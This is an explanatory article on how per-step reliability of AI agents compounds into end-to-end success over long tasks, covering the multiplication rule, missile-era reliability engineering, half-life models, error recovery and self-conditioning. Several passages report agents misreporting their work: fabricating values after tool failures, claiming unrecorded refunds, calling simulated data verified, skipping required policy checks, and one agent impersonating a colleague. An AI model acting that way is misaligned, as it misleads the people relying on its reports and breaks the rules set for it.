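# Per-step and end-to-end reliability of AI agents, and how users judge the odds on long tasks

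## Steps, runs and what counts as success

An AI agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, like calling a tool, editing a file or clicking a button, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. People give agents jobs that take dozens or hundreds of actions, such as repairing software, handling refund requests or closing a month's accounts. Calling an agent "reliable" can mean that it usually gets a single action right or that it usually completes the whole job correctly. An agent can be reliable in the first sense and still fail most of its jobs.

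In an invented but ordinary job, a small firm wants an agent to reconcile its 20 supplier invoices for the month, which means checking that each bill agrees with what the firm ordered and what its books record. The agent takes one action to open and read each invoice and another to look up the matching purchase order, which makes 40 actions. It takes about ten more to find the folder, open the ledger (the firm's record of its accounts), post corrections, compare the month's total with the ledger balance and write a short report, for a total of about 50.

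A *step* is one of those actions together with its result. A *run* is one attempt at the whole task, from the instruction to the final report. *Per-step reliability*, or p, is the probability that a single step is correct. If p is 0.98, an agent gets two steps in a hundred wrong on average. The *end-to-end success rate* is the share of runs whose final result meets the task's requirements, which here are 20 correctly matched invoices and a correct total. If we assume that all 50 steps must be right and that each succeeds or fails independently of the others, the end-to-end success rate is p⁵⁰.

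Some failed runs are obvious because the agent crashes or reports that it could not find the ledger. In a *silent failure*, the agent presents a wrong result as finished work, and a single bad step can be enough to cause one. For example, the invoice agent's purchase-order lookup might break and return nothing. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents in that position asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the tool's response plainly signalled the failure, they reported it honestly. If the invoice agent writes down a plausible order number and the other 49 steps go well, its report looks the same as one from a successful run.

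*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of bookkeeping tasks, includes a real run that failed even though its final answer looked sound. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, had to reconcile a law firm's ledger of costs advanced for clients with the firm's general accounts. It reported that the balances agreed and that only three mislabelled transactions, worth $2,950, needed correcting. It missed the main error in the task, which was that the firm had booked $23,500 of contract attorneys' fees as an expense instead of as costs advanced for a client. The answer did contain a caveat, but it concerned two other cases.

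How often agents wrongly claim success depends on the task and on whether the rate is calculated over all runs or only failed ones. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, had four models write code for mechanical parts from a written specification, then measured the parts exactly. With one try and no feedback, the agents declared the part done in 98% of attempts. In 14.1% of attempts, the part was a valid solid but failed at least one check, such as having a hole in the wrong place. Even more of the wrong claims came with code that produced no valid solid, but Rodrigues and colleagues don't count these as silent failures because the problem is obvious. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calculates the rate over failed runs only. In simulated customer service, 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs ended with the agent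 asserting something that had not happened, such as a $686 refund that did not appear in the database. Because most runs succeeded, this was about one in ten of all runs. In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check whether the agent's claims were true, only 3% of failed runs ended this way.

### Three measures of a task's length

How much work "about 50 steps" covers depends on what counts as a step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) defines a step as one thought, one action and the observation that follows. Counted this way, runs average 28 steps on SWE-bench (software repairs) and 33 on TerminalBench (command-line work), with some reaching 200. Benchek and colleagues count each turn of the model as a step, and a turn may include several tool calls. Their law-firm run took 19 turns and 41 calls. In *OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark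 of long office and desktop tasks by XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 103 steps containing 482 calls when it could batch its calls, and 190 steps when limited to one call per step. An agent that reads two invoices per turn takes fewer steps, but each has more in it to get wrong, so a value of p means little unless one knows what counts as a step.

Even with the unit fixed, the number of steps an agent took (the realized length) differs from the number a sound reference solution needs (the required length). Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. They also describe a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else,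 and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Errors make runs longer, so a run's length is partly a result of its errors. Sorting runs by observed length would class that run as a long task and count it as evidence that long tasks fail. Benchek and colleagues found a similar problem when they measured effort in tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes). Raising the token budget raised scores. But within any one budget, wherever token use and score were significantly linked, a model scored lower on the tasks where it used more tokens, most plausibly because hard tasks both use more tokens and fail more often.

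Required length avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the agent performed. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) gives each task an expected number of tool calls for a correct solution and compares it with the number the agent made. However, somebody has to pick the reference solution, and an agent may find a shorter one. For example, a script that reads all 20 invoices at once would eliminate many of the 50 steps.

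The third measure is the time a skilled person would need. It allows comparison of agents that work in different ways, and it is the basis of the *time horizon*, the task length in human working time at which an agent succeeds at a stated rate. But human time is a poor guide to the number of steps. Khanal and colleagues found that document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same human length need 15 to 25. In *OSWorld 2.0* the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, 48 times the median of the original OSWorld, yet the step count with Claude Opus 4.7 grew only about tenfold, from roughly 30 to 318. Anyone claiming that success falls with length therefore needs to specify how they measure length.

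### When a step is correct

Per-step reliability is meaningful only if correct steps can be told from wrong ones, and often they can't be, at least at the time. The invoice agent, for example, can reasonably go through the bills by date or by supplier, and open the ledger first or last. Hathidara (2026) argues in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* that because several actions may be right at any point, the correctness of a single step is ill-defined and only the eventual outcome can serve as a label.

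A run can contain wrong steps and still succeed if the agent later repairs them, which is one reason why p alone does not determine the end-to-end rate. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes shopping tasks in which a follow-up to the first request arrives partway through. An agent that fills the cart at once and then changes it earns the same full marks as one that waits for the follow-up before picking anything, as long as the cart is right at the end.

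Even in hindsight, two reasonable definitions of where a run went wrong can pick out different steps. Human labellers had marked the decisive mistake in 88 failed runs, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Wang and colleagues went through the same runs looking for the earliest step at which things went off course in a way that led to the failure. Their step came before the labellers' step in 37 of the runs, though an AI model did their annotating, so the exact count deserves some caution.

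Sometimes a run fails because of a step the model didn't take. In the law-firm run, the model never opened the document that authorized the firm to recover the fees. It read many other files, and reading them was not a mistake.

One workable convention counts a step as correct if the agent can still finish the task afterward without first undoing anything. By this rule, opening the same invoice twice is wasteful but correct, while entering a wrong amount is an error even if the agent fixes it ten steps later. The unopened document counts as an error in the final step, when the agent submitted an answer it had not finished checking. Other conventions would give different values of p for the same log.

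Most benchmarks score only the end state. Advani cites work by Cao and colleagues on "corrupt success", in which an agent reaches the right end state by a wrong procedure, such as skipping a required policy check. They found procedural violations in 27–78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had scored as successes. If the firm's rules require a manager to approve each correction, an agent that posts corrections without approval may balance the books but still breaks the rule. Whether that run counts as a success depends on whether the requirements include approval.

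### Partial credit and complete success

Once the requirements are set, someone has to decide how to score a run that meets most of them. Suppose a grader checks the supplier, amount and purchase order for each of the 20 invoices, and the agent gets everything right except one amount, which it enters as $1,840 instead of $1,480. The run scores 59 out of 60 (98%) if each check counts separately, 19 out of 20 (95%) if an invoice counts only when all three of its checks are right, and zero if only a fully correct run counts. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a study of web agents that gather and organize information, reports all three kinds of measure together.

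Partial credit also varies with the scoring rules. The wrong amount puts the month's total out by $360, so a grader who checks the total deducts a second mark for the same error. Under the rules of *WebArena-Pro* (2026), failing one requirement automatically fails any that depend on it. In *Bank-World* (2026), a set of banking tasks, failing a mandatory requirement sets the whole score to zero. More lenient rules can make an agent look better than it is. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) has a task in which an automated reviewer must flag faulty supplier invoices among 60. The score weights the share of correct flag decisions at 0.3, the share of faulty invoices caught at 0.3, naming the type of fault at 0.2 and the quality of the stated reason at 0.2. If six of the 60 are faulty, a reviewer that catches only three of them, but explains those three perfectly and raises no false alarms, scores 0.835.

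The gap is large for actual systems. *InteractiveWorld* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) tested AI assistants that guide a simulated person through everyday tasks. The best model had nearly the same partial score as the best models in the accounting and desktop benchmarks, but a very different rate of complete success.

| Benchmark | Best model | Average partial score | Complete success |
|---|---|---|---|
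| *APEX-Accounting* | Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| *InteractiveWorld* | Claude Fable 5.1 | 54.8% | 41.7% |

So a partial score of about 55% is compatible with finishing one task in ten or two in five. An average of that size can come from runs that each get a little over half of the way, or from a mixture of perfect runs and hopeless ones, and the average alone does not reveal which. (The accounting figures are also low by design, because Benchek and colleagues kept the sets of tasks on which earlier models had scored worst.)

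Partial credit helps developers compare models. As Khanal and colleagues argue, an agent that completes eight of ten subtasks is better than one that completes a single subtask, though a strict pass mark gives both zero. But partial credit doesn't account for the work of finding errors. The firm with the invoices has 19 correct out of 20, but it doesn't know which one is wrong, so it must recheck them all or accept the error. For a person deciding whether to hand over a task and rely on the result, complete success is the more useful measure, provided the list of requirements includes only what that person needs.

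### What users see and what they need to know

People usually try an agent on something small first, and see it read the right amount off an invoice or finish a job of five or six steps. Well-known benchmarks also tend to use fairly short tasks. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) takes 8 steps as representative of GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 30 for SWE-bench and the original OSWorld. But the firm has to decide whether to hand over the whole month, which depends on the end-to-end success rate at 50 steps, and few users have run the agent often enough to know that rate. Success rates on short and long tasks can differ widely. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on a set of short desktop tasks and completes 20.6% of the long ones, though the long tasks also differ in kind, so length may not explain the whole drop.

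People may underestimate how often long runs fail because they judge them by their experience with short tasks. Silent failures would add to this error, since users count them as successes until they discover the problem. But this is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt it. Users may already discount their experience with short tasks because they have used other software or generally distrust AI, and some may discount it too much. An agent that catches its own mistakes may also do better over 50 steps than its per-step reliability suggests, so a user who multiplied the per-step success rates would be too pessimistic.

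## How small error rates multiply over a long run

The invoice agent gets 98% of its steps right and needs 50 of them, so by the simplest estimate it completes the job in about 36% of its runs (0.98⁵⁰). It makes one error per run on average, but some runs contain two or three errors and others contain none. Only the error-free runs succeed.

### The rule and its assumptions

The chance that every step in a run goes right is the product of each step's chance of going right, given that all the steps before it did. This holds for any sequence of events. The *multiplication rule*, pⁿ, requires further assumptions: every step is necessary, steps fail independently, p is the same for every step, and the agent doesn't recover from errors.

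When a task needs every one of its n steps, the run succeeds exactly when all n are right. If the agent attaches the wrong purchase order to invoice 7, the reconciliation is wrong even if it matches the other 19 correctly.

Independence means that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at any other. If the agent instead got every step wrong in 2% of its runs and every step right in the rest, its per-step reliability would still be 98%, but 98% of its runs would succeed, rather than the 36% expected with independent errors.

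The assumption that every step is equally reliable is the easiest to drop, because one can multiply the separate probabilities instead. Suppose the agent's 40 lookups each succeed 99.9% of the time and the other ten steps, such as posting corrections, each succeed 95% of the time. The whole run's chance of success is then 0.999⁴⁰ × 0.95¹⁰, which is about 0.96 × 0.60, or 58%. Nearly all of the risk comes from the ten harder steps. Recovery is harder to account for, because pⁿ counts a run as a failure if the agent enters a wrong amount, even if it later fixes the error and delivers a correct result.

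The rule depends only on the chance that each step goes right when every earlier step has. The agent's behavior after an error it never repairs does not affect the result, because that run has already failed.

Real runs break all of these assumptions to some degree, so pⁿ works better as a baseline than as a forecast. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) uses it as the null model for AI performance on a well-known set of mathematical programming puzzles, with a measure of the time a person needs as the exponent. The paper notes that the model shouldn't be taken literally, since solving a puzzle often depends on one correct mathematical idea rather than a long derivation without errors.

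### An old rule from engineering

Reliability engineers used this arithmetic long before AI agents existed. According to *A brief history of reliability* (Høyland and Rausand, 1994), it came out of German missile development during the Second World War, when the first missiles all failed despite high-quality parts. Robert Lusser, a mathematician who joined the project as a consultant, derived the product law for components in series. If a system works only when all its components work, its reliability is the product of theirs. Høyland and Rausand add that the law holds only under special assumptions.

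Credit for the formula is not entirely settled. A US Department of Defense handbook hosted by NAVSEA, the Navy's engineering command, says the formula is sometimes called Lusser's law but traces the underlying theory to Eric Pieruschka. In his version, if each of n identical parts survives with probability 1/x, they all survive with probability (1/x)ⁿ, which is pⁿ with 1/x in place of p.

*Reliability in Guided Missile Systems* (Carhart, 1952) gave figures for missiles much like those for AI agents today. A missile with 50 components in series, each 99% reliable, would work 60% of the time, and one with 300 would work 5% of the time. Carhart also calculated how reliable the components must be for a missile to match the generally accepted abort rate for piloted aircraft, about 5% of missions. Each of five major components could fail only 1% of the time, or each of 50 smaller components only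 0.1% of the time.

Carhart's backward figures follow from the fact that, when failures are rare, the chance that the whole system fails is roughly the number of components times the chance that each one fails. The true chance is never higher than this product, whether or not the failures are independent, because the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances. An agent that must get 100 steps right, with a 0.1% chance of error at each, will therefore make an error in at most 10% of its runs.

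The product law reduced the reliability of missiles more than that of aircraft because missiles had few backups. An aircraft has standby components and a copilot, so a single failure need not be fatal. Carhart gave the example of a guidance system that works 75% of the time. If a second one stands ready to take over, the missile fails only when both do, which happens one time in 16, so reliability rises to 94%. This figure also assumes that failures are independent, and two systems with the same design flaw would gain less. A second check of an agent's finished work is a similar backup, but it too helps less if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the agent.

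### What the rule predicts

The table gives the end-to-end success rate under the multiplication rule.

| Per-step reliability | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 0.5% | 0.003% | below 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% | below 0.001% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 60.6% |

On ten-step tasks, the agents with p = 0.99 and p = 0.999 both look dependable. On 500-step tasks, the agent with p = 0.999 finishes about three runs in five, while the agent with p = 0.99 finishes fewer than one in a hundred. The agent with p = 0.95 would get an excellent score on a test of single steps, but it completes only about one 100-step run in 170.

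Doubling the number of steps squares the success rate, so 60.5% at 50 steps becomes 36.6% at 100. Per-step reliability of 99% over 50 steps gives almost the same success rate as 99.9% over 500, because both average half an error per run. For n steps with per-step reliability p, the average number of errors is n(1 − p). When p is close to 1, the success rate depends almost entirely on this average and is about e^(−n(1−p)), where e ≈ 2.718. An average of one error per run gives about 37% success, two give about 14% and three about 5%.

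### Working backward from a required success rate

Somebody planning to use an agent may already know what success rate they need and want to know how long a task they can hand over. Setting pⁿ equal to the required rate s and taking natural logarithms (written ln) of both sides gives n ln p = ln s, so

n = ln s / ln p.

An agent with a per-step success rate of p = 0.99 has about even odds of completing a 69-step task (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69). If the user wants a 90% chance of success, the task can have at most ten steps, and a 99% chance limits it to one.

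The per-step reliability needed to finish n steps with probability s is p = s^(1/n). A 90% chance of finishing 100 steps requires p of about 0.99895, or one error in roughly 950 steps. For the same 90% chance, the 50-step invoice job requires p of 0.9979, so the agent would have to cut its errors from about 20 per thousand steps to about two.

### Why small gains in accuracy lengthen tasks so much

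Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this rule, often presented as bad news for agents, can also be good news. They assume that step accuracy is independent and constant and that the model never corrects itself. They describe these assumptions as similar to ones the AI researcher Yann LeCun made in a 2023 slide deck. One of his slides was titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means that the models produce text one piece at a time. The paper's Proposition 1 is the formula above, rounded up to a whole step. It gives the task length at which the model's success rate falls to s as ln s / ln p. Sinha and colleagues then ask how this length changes as p improves.

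Raising per-step accuracy, p, lengthens the tasks a model can complete far more when p is already high. Raising p from 0.70 to 0.80 lengthens the task that a model completes half the time from about two steps to three. Raising it from 0.98 to 0.99, a tenth of that increase, lengthens the task from 34 steps to 69, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens it to 693. For p near 1, this length is approximately ln 2 / (1 − p), or 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. The number of steps gained from a fixed small increase in p grows with the square of 1/(1 − p). An increase of a hundredth of a percentage point adds less than one step at p = 0.99 and about 77 steps at p = 0.999.

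Sinha and colleagues also calculate the per-step accuracy a model needs to keep doubling the length of task it has an even chance of completing. Their formula gives the following sequence.

| Even-odds task length | Step accuracy needed | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 8 steps | 91.7% | |
| 16 steps | 95.8% | 4.1 points |
| 32 steps | 97.9% | 2.1 points |
| 64 steps | 98.9% | 1.1 points |
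| 128 steps | 99.5% | 0.5 points |
| 256 steps | 99.7% | 0.3 points |

Each doubling of the achievable task length needs about half the gain in per-step accuracy of the previous one. On a benchmark of single-step questions, progress would therefore seem to be running out even while the achievable length grew exponentially. On a test of 500 such questions, the improvement that doubles the length from 64 steps to 128 would reduce the number of wrong answers from about five to about three, a difference that is hard to distinguish from luck.

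This shows that shrinking gains in step accuracy are enough to produce rapid growth in task length, but not that such growth will continue. Moving from 98.9% to 99.5% adds only about half a percentage point of accuracy, but it requires removing about half of the remaining errors, and every later doubling of task length requires halving them again. The rule does not account for how hard that is. If the last errors are the hardest to remove, progress could slow even though each doubling needs only a small gain in percentage points. Sinha and colleagues also describe the calculation as illustrative, and step accuracy did not stay constant in their own experiments.

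### The half-life of an agent

The multiplication rule requires a count of steps, which depends on what one calls a step. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, avoids this problem in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) by measuring a task by the time a skilled person needs for it. He proposed that an agent has a constant *hazard rate*, meaning that an agent that has not yet failed has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time.

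To see how this relates to pⁿ, divide a task of t minutes into many short pieces of equal length. If λ is the hazard rate per minute, the agent fails in a piece of length d with probability of about λd. There are t/d pieces, so it gets through all of them with probability (1 − λd)^(t/d). As the pieces get shorter, this approaches

S(t) = e^(−λt).

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so each agent has a half-life, ln 2 / λ. It succeeds on half of tasks of that length, a quarter of tasks twice as long, and an eighth of tasks three times as long. Ord uses this to explain how an agent could manage an 8-hour task but not a 16-hour one, when the longer task might just be two of the shorter ones in a row. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

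How the task is divided also makes no difference to the odds of completing it. In Ord's example, an agent is as likely to complete a 60-minute task as it is to complete six 10-minute tasks, or one 20-minute task and forty 1-minute tasks, without failing any. This assumes that difficulty for the agent is proportional to human time, which is a substantial assumption because document tasks and software tasks that take a human equally long can need very different numbers of tool calls.

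If the hazard rate is constant, an agent halfway through a ten-hour task without an error is as likely to get through the next hour as it was to get through the first. Its odds of finishing have improved only because less work remains. Likewise, an invoice agent that has completed the first 40 of 50 steps correctly has a 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, chance of completing the rest correctly. The firm could use that figure only if it knew that the first 40 steps were correct.

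The half-life model predicts that the ratio between an agent's *time horizons* at two given success rates is the same for every agent. The time horizon at success rate s is the length t of the longest task the agent completes at that rate. Solving e^(−λt) = s gives t = −ln s / λ. Dividing by the 50% horizon cancels λ and leaves ln s / ln 0.5. For an 80% success rate, this is 0.223 / 0.693, so the 80% horizon is about 0.32 times the 50% horizon.

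| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | For an agent with a 10-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | about 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 52 seconds |

The 69 is the same number as before, because an agent succeeds 99% of the time on a task lasting 1/69 of the half-life, and 69 of those in a row bring it down to even odds. So an agent described as able to do ten-hour tasks, because it succeeds at 50% of them, would on this model be 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes.

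Ord also estimated when higher reliability would arrive. In his data, the 50% horizon had been doubling every seven months. If that continued, the 80% horizon would reach any given length about one year after the 50% horizon did, the 90% horizon after about two years, and the 99% horizon after about four. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would take a little over three doublings, or about two years at that pace. Faster doubling would shorten the waits in proportion.

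The data came from METR, a research organization that measures what AI agents can do. It had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning, and fitted a two-parameter log-logistic curve to each agent's success rate. Ord drew one-parameter exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. His curves fitted some agents better than METR's did and others worse, and he judged them about as good overall. For the best model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio is 0.25, which Ord considered close enough, given the noise, to the 0.32 that an exponential curve predicts.

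He had not run a formal statistical comparison and called the results "merely suggestive". He claimed only that something like a constant hazard rate appeared to be roughly true on this set of tasks. It was unknown whether this applied to other kinds of work. All of METR's tasks could be scored automatically, for instance, and none involved dealing with other agents.

Ord pointed out that a constant hazard rate within each task could also explain why METR had found nearly the same doubling time for the 50% horizon (212 days) and the 80% horizon (213 days). Halving a constant rate doubles the horizon at every success rate, so a hazard rate that halved every seven months across successive AI models would produce both figures. The explanation depends on the rate being constant, because if the hazard falls as a task goes on, halving it throughout more than doubles the horizons.

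In February 2026, after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, Ord dropped the assumption that the failure rate is constant. He concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent's risk of failure probably falls as it gets further into a task. If so, the 99% horizon is probably even shorter than 1/69 of the 50% horizon, though Ord now considers any estimate of it deeply uncertain. However, Zhao argues in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that curves of success against task length cannot show whether the risk of failure within a task falls, rises or stays constant.

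## Why real runs depart from the multiplication rule

Under the multiplication rule, a run fails at its first error and every step is equally hard. Real agents repair some of their errors, but one error can also lead to others, and some tasks are much harder than others of the same length. These differences can raise or lower the end-to-end success rate, so pⁿ can be too low for one agent and too high for another.

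### Errors that the agent repairs

Suppose the invoice agent gets 5% of its steps wrong but notices and repairs 80% of those errors before the run ends. Then 1% of its steps leave an unrepaired error (0.05 × 0.20), so it completes the 50-step job in about 61% of its runs (0.99⁵⁰). If it repaired nothing, it would complete 8% (0.95⁵⁰). Repairing 90% of the errors instead of 80% would raise the rate from 61% to 78%, as would making half as many errors and still repairing 80% of them.

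This arithmetic holds only if repairs are harmless, and some aren't. Wang and colleagues cite UndoBench, a benchmark in which agents sometimes received no confirmation that an action had gone through. When they just tried again, in 53% of trials the action took effect twice. An invoice agent that did this would post the same correction twice, leaving the ledger wrong in the opposite direction.

An error can also become permanent before the agent notices it. Wang and colleagues describe a model in which a run is in one of three states: correct, recoverable or lost (they call these clean, contaminated and failed). At each step, a correct run picks up an error with probability q and becomes recoverable. A recoverable run returns to correct with probability r, becomes lost with probability b, and otherwise stays recoverable. A lost run stays lost. For the invoice agent, a wrong amount might be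 recoverable until the firm pays the bill.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the model with q = 3% and b = 5%, which they chose as examples rather than measured. The table gives their formula's results after 100 steps for three values of r.

| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Correct | Recoverable | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| 10% | 36% | 8% | 56% |
| 25% | 58% | 6% | 36% |

In a long enough run, every error is either repaired or becomes permanent, and the chance of repair is r / (r + b). With r = 25%, that chance is five in six, so only one error in six makes the run fail. The 3% error rate per step therefore works out to an effective failure rate of 3% / 6, or 0.5%, per step. At that rate, the chance of completing 100 steps is about 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 61%, close to the 58% in the table.

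Runs that end in the recoverable state still contain an error, so they can become silent failures. With no recovery, 6% of runs end in that state and 5% end correctly.

An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it, and some errors are much easier to notice than others. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Obada Kraishan, who injected faults into agents' tools. The agents flagged the fault in 91% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59% when it returned a plausible wrong value. The invoice agent would therefore be more likely to recover from a lookup that crashes than from one that returns the wrong purchase order.

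### Evidence that agents overlook

It is harder to establish how often agents recover in practice. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, which were mostly answering research questions. Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, read each run in full and recorded where the fatal error began, how it spread and whether anything in the run contradicted it. No human annotated the runs in the same way, so it is uncertain how accurate these records are.

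The errors tended to begin early. In the 88 runs for which Wang and colleagues calculated the error's position, the median error began 18% of the way through. The median gap between the error and its visible result was 67% of the run's length.

Early first errors do not mean that the start of a run is riskier than the rest, because even with a constant error rate, the first error in a failed run tends to come in the first half. If the invoice agent gets 2% of its steps wrong, half of its failed runs contain an error by step 19 of 50, or 38% of the way through. For an agent that averaged 3.7 errors per run, the median first error would come 18% of the way through. Errors also make runs longer, as when an agent waits for a reply that will never come, and each extra step after an error puts that error earlier as a share of the run.

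Before the failure, the agents in 68 of the 95 runs (72%) had information that contradicted the error. In 41 of these runs, the evidence was in an agent's input, but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on unchanged. For example, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

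An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and there was some response in 34, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept its mistaken belief. The lack of full repairs is less surprising because Wang and colleagues recorded only errors that led to the final failure, which excluded any that were fully repaired.

The agents did repair other errors. In 11 runs, human labellers blamed an earlier step than Claude did, and in most of these that step was a real mistake that the agents later fixed. A sample of failed runs cannot show what share of all errors agents repair, but the unused evidence suggests it could be higher.

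Returning to an earlier point in the run would often not be enough to prevent the failure. Claude judged that in 56 of the 95 runs the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop. An agent restored to just before the error would have followed the same faulty plan. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents to test this.

Some runs also fail for reasons outside any of the agent's steps. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the lead agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Wang and colleagues found these cases with a text search, so the counts do not depend on Claude's judgment. Failures like these lower the end-to-end success rate even if every step the agent takes is correct.

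### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent may recover from an error, but further errors make recovery less likely. In the three-state model, if earlier errors cut an agent's recovery rate from 25% to 10% per step, the share of runs that end correctly falls from 58% to 36%.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models make more errors after seeing their own errors, using a task that requires no planning. Each model received a dictionary that mapped common five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

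The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Errors carried forward from earlier turns therefore cannot fully explain the decline.

To separate the effect of a longer history from the effect of errors in it, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, controlled how many were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length caused some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as they added errors to the history, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

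Larger model size helped with long tasks but not with earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which have between 235 billion and about a trillion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but got worse as the share of wrong answers in it rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, which may contain more mistakes if the text is already full of them.

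The Qwen3 "thinking" models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right instead of continuing the text plausibly. They also suggest that earlier turns may have less influence on each new one because the models' input omits their previous reasoning. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

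This evidence of resistance comes from a single family of models. Sinha and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and other leading models of 2025, but only on how many additions they could do in one turn. GPT-5 did 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet did 432. That test has no earlier answers to corrupt, so it doesn't show whether those models or their successors resist self-conditioning over many turns.

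When asked to check their earlier answers, Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks used up their context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from checking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it.

When Sinha and colleagues showed a model only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer, but their task requires nothing from the past except the latest total. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports the opposite result on tasks such as tracking several account balances. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of success by about a third with the full history and by about half with a shortened one. Removing old turns removes the errors in them, but it can also remove information the agent still needs.

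Self-conditioning is harder to detect in realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues went through failed runs that other researchers had annotated and looked for agents that repeated or built on their own mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). They based these estimates on the annotations alone and had no comparison runs without the early mistake.

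Wang and colleagues collect other evidence, some of it stronger. In repeated runs of the same tasks by the same models, Wilson Lee found that after an agent made an unusual tool call, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual too. When GPT-4 edited software, it eventually made a successful edit 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. This drop is weaker evidence because, although the failed edit may have made the next one harder, the agent may instead have been working on a difficult file.

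Self-conditioning also makes p harder to measure. If p is the average over all steps, it includes the steps an agent takes after it has gone wrong. That average understates the agent's reliability while the run is still correct, which is the figure the multiplication rule requires. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* reports that average per-step accuracy fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, and interprets this as a rising hazard rate. But the paper also finds that agents rarely recovered from an error, so the average would fall as more runs went wrong, even if the hazard rate among the correct runs never changed.

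### Tasks of mixed difficulty

Suppose an agent handles two kinds of task equally often. Its per-step reliability is 0.999 on the easy kind and 0.95 on the hard kind. The multiplication rule holds exactly for each kind.

| Steps | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | Prediction from the 5-step average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 77.4% | 88% | 88% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 7.7% | 51% | 29% |

Someone who saw only the 88% average on short tasks would expect the agent to complete 0.88¹⁰, or about 28%, of tasks ten times as long. It actually completes 51%, because it still finishes nearly all of the easy ones. Multiplying the average underestimates success on longer tasks for any mixture of difficulties, as long as the share of each difficulty stays the same. This is because raising each success rate to a power and then averaging gives a result at least as high as averaging first and then raising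 to that power.

The mixture also makes the hazard rate appear to fall, even though the agent becomes no more reliable during a run. At the first step, 2.55% of runs fail. By step 50, most of the hard runs have failed and 93% of the runs that are still correct are easy ones, so only about 0.5% of the remaining runs fail at the next step.

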